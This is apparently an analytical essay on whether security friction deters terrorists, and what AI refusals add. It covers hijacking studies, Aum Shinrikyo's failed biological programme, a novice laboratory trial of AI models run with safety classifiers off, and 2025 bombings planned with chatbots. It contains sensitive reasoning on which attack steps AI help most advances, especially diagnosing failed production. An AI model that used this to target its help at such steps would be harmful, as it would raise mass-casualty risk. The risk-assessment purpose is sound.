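The "policy" here is the combination of metal detectors, police at the checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba, all from early 1973. The changes in the table are their estimates of β converted into percentages, and the ranges come from the estimates' standard errors.

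| Hijacking attempts | Number | Estimated change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From American airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| By non-terrorists | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues' best estimate is that terrorist hijacking attempts fell by almost half, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance on their one-tailed test. Their conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings is therefore too strong. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers was well within what chance could produce, and they call it only weak support for their hypothesis.

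The difference may also have had more to do with where the flights began than with the hijackers' motives. In the separate analysis of which hijackings succeeded, only five of the terrorist cases began at an American airport, where the new rules applied first and most strictly. The estimate for terrorists (−47%) is almost the same as the one for all flights from other countries (−48%).

There are still good reasons to expect political hijackers to be harder to deter. Dugan and colleagues start from a simple rule, that a person offends if

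*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit of success and *C* the cost of failure. Someone who wants a ransom gets nothing if the police arrest him on the runway. A political hijacker may get publicity for his cause even if he is caught or killed. If that publicity is worth *A*, he goes ahead when

*A* + *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose *B* and *C* are both 100. The ransom hijacker then needs a chance of success above 50%. If *A* is 60, the political hijacker needs only 20%, so a measure that cut the chance from 60% to 30% would stop the ransom hijacker but not the political one. A search at the gate, unlike a longer prison sentence, could also reduce *A*, because a man arrested in a queue gets far less attention than one holding a planeload of hostages.

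Dugan and colleagues found that a run of successful hijackings raised the rate of non-terrorist attempts but found no such effect among terrorists. They cite an estimate by Holden that each successful American hijacking for extortion led to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. A barrier that stops a non-terrorist hijacker may therefore also prevent attempts by imitators.

Their data also undercut Clarke's claim that baggage screening had virtually eliminated hijacking. Hijackings from American airports climbed back to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. There were none from 1992 to 1999, but other countries had 31 in 1993 alone.

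### Hostages taken elsewhere

Terrorists who gave up hijacking planes could still attack in other ways. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such shifts in quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect one type rising as another falls. They combined this with estimates of how the counts changed when each of six policies began.

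After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes other complex attacks as replacing hijackings one for one. That would be far more displacement than studies of ordinary crime usually find. An earlier paper, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), also found that other kinds of hostage-taking rose, and it found no discernible effect from international agreements.

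This result is hard to reconcile with Dugan and colleagues' conclusion. If metal detectors had no effect on terrorist hijackers, those hijackers had no reason to switch to kidnapping. The result fits better with the study's estimate of a 47% fall.

Hijackings, kidnappings and sieges have much in common, since each gives a group hostages to bargain with and days of news coverage. Hsu and Apel (2015) considered this kind of similarity when they re-examined the airport metal detectors in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*. They object to treating displacement as inevitable in debates about counterterrorism, because research on ordinary crime suggests that it depends on the specific features of the incidents and that diffusion of benefits is common.

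Economists have a further reason to doubt that displacement cancels the whole benefit. Enders and Sandler assume that a terrorist group has limited resources and chooses the kind of attack that achieves the most with them. Suppose a group has 100 units of resources and values a hijacking and a kidnapping equally. A hijacking takes 10 units and a kidnapping 12.5, so the group carries out ten hijackings. If security doubles the resources needed for a hijacking, the group switches entirely to kidnapping but can carry out only eight, so there are fewer attacks. Whether there is less harm depends on what happens to the victims.

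### Seven usable studies

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, reviewed the evidence on what works against terrorism. It began with more than 20,000 publications and narrowed them to 354, then to 80 that seemed to involve some evaluation. Only 21 of these tested whether a measure had any effect, and ten did so with moderate rigour. Three of the ten were medical, and none of the other seven was a randomised experiment.

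The seven studies are also not fully independent. Enders, Sandler or their colleague Cauley wrote or co-wrote four of them, and five used versions of the same chronology of attacks. Errors in that chronology, or more complete records of some kinds of attack than others, could affect most of the evidence.

Lum and colleagues concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may shift attacks to other forms. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's rating service, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on them. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, was followed by more attacks in the short run. American spending on homeland security outside the Defense Department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. Lum and colleagues mainly objected that spending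 had outpaced evaluation, and having little evidence that a measure works does not show that it fails.

### A barrier and bomb ingredients

In 2002, after a wave of suicide bombings, Israel began building a barrier in and around the West Bank. Perry, Apel, Newman and Clarke concluded in 2017 that it had prevented suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths, with little sign of displacement. That is a better result than Enders and Sandler found for metal detectors, perhaps because a long barrier obstructs more kinds of attack than a metal detector does.

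However, two of the four researchers had created the framework that the study supports. Israel carried out large military operations in the same years, and the Palestinian uprising subsided, so the barrier's effect is difficult to isolate. The barrier has also cut many Palestinians off from their land, work and relatives, a harm that a count of attacks does not measure.

Controls on the ingredients of homemade explosives impose much less on the public. The European Union has restricted the sale of certain chemicals to ordinary buyers since 2014, and it tightened the rules in 2021. Sellers must also report suspicious purchases. The restriction adds effort, and the reports add a risk of being detected, even for a buyer willing to make the effort. An AI service adds both when it combines refusals with monitoring. But homemade bombs are too rare, and the threat changes too much from year to year,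 for a simple count of attacks to show what the restriction achieved.

### Learning, symbolism and luck

Terrorists may study a defence until they find what its designers took for granted. Before September 2001, American screeners let small knives through, and American policy had long been not to resist hijackers who wanted to fly to Cuba, because cooperation seemed least likely to get anyone killed. Both practices made sense if hijackers wanted to land, but the September 11 attackers intended to use the planes as weapons.

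Defenders can also learn, sometimes very quickly. Passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September 2001 fought back that same morning, and it crashed in a field instead of reaching its target in Washington. Airlines later installed reinforced cockpit doors. These responses don't refute the objection, but they show that the outcome depends on how quickly each side adapts, which puts a defence that takes years to change at a disadvantage.

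A target's symbolic value may also outweigh the trouble of attacking it. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and others destroyed it in 2001. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that the first bomb cost about $400 and did $550 million of damage, so even a large proportional increase in its cost would hardly have mattered. One reply is that such cases are memorable but not typical, since convenience predicted terrorists' choices better than symbolism did in the test that ProtectUK describes. That finding is more reassuring for people who guard ordinary places than for those who guard famous ones.

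Sandler also quotes the letter the Irish Republican Army sent in 1984 after it failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher: "we have only to be lucky once." Repeated attempts do make a success more likely. A group that makes ten attempts, each with a 20% chance, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts use up money and people, and the survivors may end up in prison. If security halves both the number of attempts and the chance of each, the probability falls to 41%, which is still high but less than half of what it was.

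Terrorist attacks are so rare, and their death tolls vary so much, that it is hard to evaluate prevention statistically. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people, compared with 3,495 in all the transnational attacks recorded from 1988 to 2000. A researcher who counted deaths from hijacking up to August 2001 would have judged airport security a success, but would have judged the same screening a disaster if the count had run to December. Evaluators can partly get round this by counting attempts, or by sending testers through checkpoints with mock weapons. Such tests measure whether a barrier works, but not how many people it discourages or where those people go instead.

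### Fewer attacks, different attacks or less deadly ones

Tighter security reduced hijackings. Landes found a large fall that began when security tightened, and so did Dugan and colleagues, using different methods. The two studies are not independent, because both took much of their data from the US Federal Aviation Administration. There is also fairly good evidence that terrorists switched to other kinds of attack, though it comes largely from one group of economists. There is little sign that terrorism became rarer or less deadly overall. The table adds up the yearly US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces.

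| Years | Transnational attacks | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per attack | Injured per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 4,092 | 2,783 | 4,799 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| 1980–89 | 5,429 | 4,393 | 11,589 | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| 1990–99 | 3,827 | 2,490 | 19,894 | 0.65 | 5.2 |

Attacks became more common in the decade after screening began. By the 1990s they were less common again, and deaths per attack were about the same as in the 1970s, but injuries per attack had quadrupled. More than half of the people injured in the 1990s were injured in 1995 and 1998. Wars, state sponsors and new movements affected all these totals, so we can't use them to judge whether metal detectors worked.

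Enders and Sandler later estimated that an attack after the Cold War was 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone than an earlier one. Sandler attributed this mostly to the rise of religious groups, which were more willing to cause casualties, but he thought security had also contributed. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), when governments protected buildings, terrorists turned to people, so there were fewer incidents but more casualties.

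Airport screening may have had a similar drawback. Before 2001, hijackers usually wanted their passengers alive, either to bargain with or to shield themselves on a flight to Havana. If some of those who gave up hijacking turned to assassination, the substitute may well have been worse. Substitution is less of a worry with a weapon that could kill thousands, because most alternatives would do less harm.

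## Who has tried to cause mass casualties with chemical or biological weapons, and what held them back?

Very few people have ever tried to use a weapon that could kill thousands. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists once predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Databases that researchers built after those predictions show how far events fell short of them.

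### Counting the attempts

The most complete counts come from START, a centre for terrorism research at the University of Maryland. START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024 involving violent non-state actors and these four kinds of weapon. That is about 17 a year, but many were not attacks. START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* describes an older database of 517 events, which include failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks. Only 224 were actual uses of a weapon.

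One group can account for several events, and some attackers target a single victim. The number of attackers behind the 593 events who wanted to kill many people must therefore be much smaller than 593, though nobody knows how much smaller.

According to War on the Rocks, the older database excludes incidents with criminal, personal or idiosyncratic motives, so it would omit a lone poisoner with a private grudge. No database can include undiscovered plots. Other errors inflate the totals. The compilers of most earlier datasets treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an event had happened, according to START's *CBRN Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Portal*.

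A stricter count, *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, uses the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2018 and excludes ambiguous cases.

| Weapon | Attacks | Killed | Injured | Killed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 347 | 921 | 13,361 | 2.7 |
| Biological | 31 | 9 | 806 | 0.3 |
| Radiological | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The 390 attacks killed a total of 930 people in 49 years, so no single attack killed a thousand. A few incidents account for a large share of the casualties. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack injured more than 6,000 people, which would be nearly half of all the injuries in the table.

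### Why the rate is so uncertain

If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

e^(−λ*T*).

If terrorists killed at least a thousand people with a chemical or biological weapon once every 16 years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such attack in 49 years. The record therefore cannot quite rule out a rate that high, and it is also consistent with a rate of one attack in a thousand years.

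Attempts are also hard to count. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon: one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Two efforts average one every 11 years between 1990 and 2011, when the study he drew on first appeared, with a 95% range from one every three years to one every 90.

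Serious attempts are so rare that a real change in their rate could go unnoticed for a long time. If AI doubled the rate from one a decade to two, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one in the next ten years. To learn sooner whether AI matters, researchers have to look at what stopped people in the past and test whether AI helps overcome it. Unfortunately, as *Pick Your POICN* notes, most scholarship on past attempts relies on theory or on a handful of prominent cases.

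### Aum Shinrikyo

The most prominent case by far is Aum Shinrikyo, which began in 1984 as a small yoga studio in Tokyo. The main account of its weapons is a study by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his team, who interviewed former members in prison, some of them on death row. The second edition, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), describes the limits of this evidence. Interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological programme never spoke to the team.

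The cult had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989, and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. By the time the cult ran for parliament in February 1990, he and his inner circle had killed a member who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer, the lawyer's wife and their baby son. The cult spent about $7 million on the campaign. Asahara himself won 1,783 of half a million votes, and afterwards he set out to hasten the apocalypse.

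The cult first tried botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce. In 1990 members made hundreds of tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin, and sprayed the liquid from trucks at two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival religious group's headquarters. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but did not become ill.

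In 1992 the cult started again, this time with anthrax. When it released its anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential district in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Further releases from a truck in Tokyo also seem to have harmed no one. The cult also returned to botulinum toxin in 1993 and failed again.

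The cult's chemists had more success and made sarin, a nerve agent. Members released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. The two attacks together killed 20, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the cult never got its sarin factory working and relied on what it could make in a laboratory. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the inner circle, told them that mass production was only a few years away.

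### A skilled insider and a lone killer

Whoever sent the anthrax letters succeeded, on a small scale, where Aum had failed. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued the wrong scientist and later paid him a settlement. In 2010 it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army for decades, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

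If the FBI is right, the attacker already had the training, the material and a laboratory, and did not need an adviser. The dispute is mostly about who did it, and few people on either side think the attacker was a novice.

Anders Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or could have produced it. In July 2011 he killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and guns, almost four times as many as died in Aum's two sarin attacks. He is an imperfect example of failure, since he may never have seriously tried to get anthrax. But he wanted to kill as many people as he could, considered a biological weapon, and ended up using weapons he could buy or build himself.

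### Four obstacles

Aum's biologists lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. When Danzig presented the study, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The head of the programme had studied viruses, which require different skills. Danzig thought chemistry was easier because someone with the right training can follow a recipe, and the cult had a man with a master's degree in chemistry.

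This obstacle works just like friction for the offender, though it isn't a situational measure because nobody created it to prevent crime. An AI system's refusal leaves the obstacle in place and adds little friction of its own. Aum Shinrikyo did not overcome it despite three years of intermittent work on biological weapons, which are not known to have hurt anyone. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took this as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very difficult, because the cult had money, dedicated staff and plenty of motivation. Bleek is less reassured because he thinks bungling explains Aum's troubles about as well as the difficulty of the task does, and a later group may be more competent.

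Much of the bungling came from how the cult ran itself. Asahara gave authority and money to devoted followers who were poorly placed to judge the work. They exaggerated their progress to please him, and he killed people who dissented. Members also chased fantasies, including a trip to Serbia to read up on earthquake machines. Their determination was part of the problem, because the devotion that kept them working also made them unwilling to admit that the work had failed. Such disorder is a weakness of the offender that no one can impose or count on, so it isn't friction. But it does make friction more effective, since a group that hides its failures from its leader takes longer to correct them.

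Fear of exposure is friction in the full sense that criminologists give the term. The cult chose not to get its bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because investigators might trace them, so it started with worse material. It also kept most of the work within an inner circle of about a dozen people, which protected the secret but cut the programme off from people with the right skills. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma.

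The police slowed Aum's weapons programmes without realising how much. When they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, Aum assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. Danzig's team calls the police's pursuit of the cult remarkably lax, yet even this attention made Aum shelve its programmes several times. Aum's determination overcame its fear each time, but the fear delayed its work by years and left it with fewer potential helpers.

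The last obstacle to a biological attack was that other weapons were easier. Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. His turn to sarin was displacement, which is a result of friction rather than a kind of friction. Displacement to a less powerful weapon reduces harm only if the first weapon would have worked. Sarin killed 20 people, which was far less harm than the plague Asahara had hoped for, but his biological programme was harming nobody, so the switch made the cult more dangerous.

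### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have tested the lack of hands-on skill most directly of these obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, while earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

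The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore comes close to measuring how much the models would help an attacker who had already got past the classifiers, which is also the most help the classifiers could prevent.

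The trial's main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four participants with AI and five without it did so, or 5.2% and 6.6% of their groups. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though it is quite possible that there is none, and AI is unlikely to have tripled the chance of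 success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its result should be treated as tentative.

The chat logs contain a possible reason for the small benefit. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed design, and a beginner couldn't tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if they lacked tacit knowledge, because a video shows how a technique looks when done properly.

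A real attacker's task would be harder than the trial participants' in some ways and easier in others. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it broke the work into separate tasks, so participants skipped obstacles that an attacker would have to face in secret. But they worked for a wage and had at most 156 hours, while Aum kept trying for five years.

### Better scores and newer models

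The UK AI Security Institute's results point to a larger effect. It wrote questions about common problems in experiments and gave them to specialists and AI models. By late 2025, every leading model it tested beat the specialists, who scored 44%, and the best model scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook specialists at diagnosing problems from photographs, which people would normally ask an experienced colleague to do.

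These tests assess the model, whereas Hong and colleagues tested people using a model. The two kinds of test differ greatly because a specialist, unlike a novice, knows which question to ask and can spot a bad answer. The institute does say that novices in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, and keen participants may have both used the model more and worked harder in other ways. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success, but they could check only one task, and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

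The institute did have a comparison group for planning, though not for laboratory work. It found that AI multiplied beginners' odds of writing a workable plan by 4.7, which means the success rate itself rose by less than that. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the figure for the AI group would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. That is still a much larger effect than any in the laboratory trial.

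The models in all these studies are now at least a year old, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model. The closest thing is a planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview and 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. People with some training may therefore gain more than complete beginners. Bleek and Danzig also worry about such people, because Aum's biologist was a trained scientist working just outside his field.

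AI could weaken the other obstacles too, though no one has tested this in an experiment. A group afraid to recruit a specialist could consult a model instead, which would ease the conflict between secrecy and skill that held Aum back. Consulting a hosted model would still carry some of the risk of exposure that recruiting does, but an offline model would not. A follower who was afraid to tell Asahara that the product was useless could have used a model to find out privately that it was, though he might still not have told him.

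### Does persistence defeat friction?

Danzig and colleagues read Aum's history as a warning, because the cult persisted through accidents and failures and eventually produced a working weapon. Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. On this reading, friction is nearly pointless against groups that want to cause mass casualties, because they will keep trying until something works.

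The same history supports the opposite reading. Aum had money, land, scientists and years of nearly undisturbed work, and its biological programme still failed because it lacked knowledge that an experienced bacteriologist could have supplied. If a refusal keeps that knowledge from an attacker, persistence alone may not be enough.

Which reading is right depends on what a group learns from failure. In the earlier example, a group that makes ten attempts with a 20% chance each has an 89% chance of at least one success. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the group has made a basic mistake it can't detect, which spoils every attempt. The chance of success in ten attempts falls to 45%, and it can never exceed 50% however many more attempts the group makes. An adviser who found the mistake would bring the chance back to 89%. These numbers are invented, but Aum's biologists do seem to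 have repeated an error they couldn't see. Bleek's best guess is that they never had a harmful organism, in which case no amount of spraying would have helped.

So the most important help to withhold from a persistent group is probably an explanation of why its last attempt failed. The institute found models furthest ahead of specialists on this kind of question. The argument applies much less to chemical weapons, where Aum's own chemist knew enough, and hardly at all to an insider like the one the FBI described.

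Persistence also gives others time to intervene. According to the study, as quoted in Fox News' *Study*, "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". The study adds that trial and error entail risk. In Aum's case, almost nobody used that time. The police had a sample of the cult's anthrax in 1993 but did not test it. Because of friction, they had almost two more years before the subway attack.

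## At which steps of an attack does AI assistance matter?

The value of AI help with an attack, and of refusing it, depends on which step the help concerns. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists apparently never made anything harmful to spray, so advice about driving routes would have done little for the group, while help in the laboratory might have done a great deal. Criminologists use a method called crime script analysis to break crimes into steps.

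### Crimes as scripts

In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from the cognitive scientists Schank and Abelson, who had proposed that people remember a familiar routine as a series of scenes. In a restaurant, for example, customers enter, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. A script can have variants, called tracks, such as one for fast-food restaurants, where customers pay before they eat.

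A crime script also has roles, props and locations. The roles include victims and unwitting helpers as well as offenders, and the props include tools and vehicles. If a scene can't go ahead without a certain person, object or place, that suggests a point at which to intervene. Cornish offers a general template, from preparation through the main act to the aftermath and exit, so that analysts look for scenes they might otherwise miss. For instance, police who investigate car theft may know a lot about how thieves disguise stolen cars, because that helps to identify the cars, but less about how to prevent the theft.

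His most detailed example is "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which he divides into five scenes. The other entries in this table are simple illustrations.

| Scene | Role | Prop or place | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Thief | Car park | Engine immobilisers |
| Concealment | Garage owner | Rented garage | Checks on tenants |
| Disguise | Mechanic | False number plates | Identity numbers on several parts |
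| Marketing | Seller | Classified advertisement | Checks on advertisers |
| Disposal | Buyer | Ownership papers | A public register of stolen cars |

If each of the five scenes can be carried out in two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes through the crime, though Cornish expects offenders to settle on a few that work. Blocking one of the two ways to disguise a car would still leave 16 routes, but blocking both would leave none, so a scene with few alternatives is a good place to intervene.

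Experienced offenders usually have alternatives ready. Cornish points out that crime scripts, unlike restaurant scripts, have to work in a hostile environment, and that they develop mainly as offenders learn to overcome obstacles. Beginners' scripts are sketchier, so the same obstacle is more likely to stop them. The intervention also has to suit the offender's purpose. For example, checking who rents garages won't stop joyriders, because they abandon the car the same night.

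### How far to trust a script

Crime scripts have become popular. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviews more than 100 of them from 1994 to 2018. An earlier version, a chapter of Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, covers the years to 2016 and includes 100 original scripts from 61 publications. Only three of those publications relied entirely on data their authors had collected themselves. Many used existing sources such as court records and police reports, and eleven gave no source for their data.

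Few researchers seem to have checked a finished script. One team used its script of child sex trafficking to brainstorm ways to prevent the crime, but did not test the ideas or compare the session with one held without a script. Four studies discussed whether their original data were reliable, but a script can be wrong even if the data behind it are reliable.

In one of Dehghanniri's own experiments, people wrote scripts for the same filmed shop robbery, and the scripts differed greatly in completeness. In another, people who knew what their script was for tended to include details that suited that purpose and leave out others. An AI company that writes a script to decide what its model should refuse may therefore concentrate on questions people could ask a chatbot and neglect the steps that involve buying, carrying or hiding things.

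Twelve of the 100 scripts concerned terrorism. Dehghanniri lists types such as shootings, hostage-taking and vehicle bombs, but no chemical or biological attacks. Some researchers may have kept scripts for such attacks secret to avoid helping attackers, but there are also very few cases to base one on.

### A script for a mass-casualty plot

The table below gives a broad script for a plot to kill many people. Real plots are less orderly, because plotters work on several steps at once and return to earlier ones after a failure.

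| Step | What AI could supply | What else the step depends on | Who might intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Encouragement | Grievances, beliefs, other people | Family, friends, threat assessors |
| Choice of method | Comparisons between methods | A realistic view of one's own abilities | AI companies |
| Acquisition | Information about what to get | Money, access, a believable reason to buy | Sellers, licensing authorities |
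| Production | Instructions, explanations of failures | Manual skill, equipment, time, privacy | AI companies, neighbours |
| Delivery | Help with planning | Getting to the target, luck | Guards, police, bystanders |

AI can help most when a plotter is choosing a method and when production goes wrong, because the obstacle then is often a lack of knowledge. It can help less with acquiring materials, since knowing what to buy doesn't provide a licence or a legitimate reason to buy it. Production also requires manual skill, which the novices in Active Site's trial seemed to lack even with AI help.

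Secrecy matters at every step. Cornish notes that when a crime has more roles than willing people, the organisers must use the same people repeatedly or accept less suitable ones. A chatbot can fill the role of technical adviser, but it can't store chemicals or drive a truck.

### Two explosions in 2025

Two men who caused explosions in the United States in 2025 had consulted chatbots beforehand. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks and fuel inside it exploded. The day before he rented the truck, he had asked ChatGPT how to acquire and use explosive materials, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

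CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that the bomber looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. These questions concerned production, acquisition and secrecy. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer". MPR News (2025) reported that he said he knew of no earlier case in the country in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

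That doesn't show that Livelsberger needed ChatGPT's help. He was a trained soldier who used goods anyone can buy, and he could have used a search engine to find out where to get fireworks. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive, but that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. A federal explosives official also said the result could have been much greater, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. ChatGPT probably saved him some time, but nothing in these accounts suggests it got him past a step he would have failed without it.

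The second explosion, on 17 May, did much more damage. Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not exist, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring several other people and destroying the building. He had used AI for help with production. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records from an AI chat application that he used in January to research how to make powerful explosions.

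Prosecutors alleged that another man, Daniel Park, had supplied him with large amounts of a chemical used in homemade explosives. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Park had been buying it since October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after that. Three days after the January chat, Park came to stay for two weeks, and the two men ran experiments in a garage. Investigators found handwritten notes about explosives at Park's home.

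Bartkus apparently had a supplier, a human adviser and somewhere to practise. The chatbot may have helped him improve the bomb, but if it had refused, he would still have had Park's help. No court tested these allegations, because Park died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*.

Other people had chances to notice the plot. Relatives knew about the experiments but did not raise concerns with officials, and Park bought the chemical online in several separate purchases. The chat company also had a chance, since Bartkus's conversation took place 115 days before his attack. Livelsberger's took place only five days before the Las Vegas attack, so even a company that noticed it immediately would have had very little time to act.

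Both men used explosives, which take far less skill to make than a biological weapon, so AI help might matter more in a biological plot. The cases are also a biased sample, because police searched these men's chat records after they had carried out attacks, and a person who gave up after a refusal would leave no attack to investigate.

### The arithmetic of linked steps

Suppose a plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and failure at any step ends the attempt, as in the earlier five-step example. Suppose also that AI help raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 80%. These numbers are invented.

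| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the plot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| AI helps at two steps | 0.8² × 0.5³ | 8.0% |
| A refusal blocks the help at one of them | 0.8 × 0.5⁴ | 5.0% |
| The refused person gets weaker help elsewhere, worth 70% | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5³ | 7.0% |

Blocking AI help at one step removes 3.0 of the 4.9 percentage points that AI had added, or about 60%. It removes more than half because the two improvements multiply. In the last row, substituting a weaker model brings the blocked step back to 70% and restores two of the three points.

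The benefit also depends on how hard the step is without help. If production has only a 1% chance of success, perfect help with the other four steps can't raise the plot's chance above 1%. Raising production's chance from 1% to 50% would make the plot fifty times as likely to succeed. At a step that nine in ten plotters already complete, even perfect help would make the plot only one-ninth more likely to succeed.

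### When the steps depend on one another

The table treats the steps as independent, but someone who is good at one step is often good at the others. Suppose half of all plotters are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half are novices with a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but 29.5% of plots succeed instead of 3.1%, and skilled plotters account for nearly all the successes.

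Now suppose AI raises the novices' chance at two steps from 10% to 70% and does nothing for the skilled plotters. The average at those steps rises to 80%, as before, but the overall success rate rises by only about 0.02 percentage points, because the novices still have three hard steps to get through. A refusal that blocked this help would prevent almost no successful attacks. Testers who measure improvement at separate steps and then multiply the averages could greatly overestimate the danger. They need to follow the same people through as much of the sequence as they safely can.

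This is less reassuring than it sounds, because novices' chance of success climbs steeply as AI helps with more steps. In the same example, a novice succeeds 0.05% of the time with help at two steps, 2.4% with help at four and 16.8% with help at all five. A trial may find little effect today only because one or two obstacles remain. A later model that helped novices overcome those obstacles would raise the risk much more than its predecessors did, even if it were only slightly more capable.

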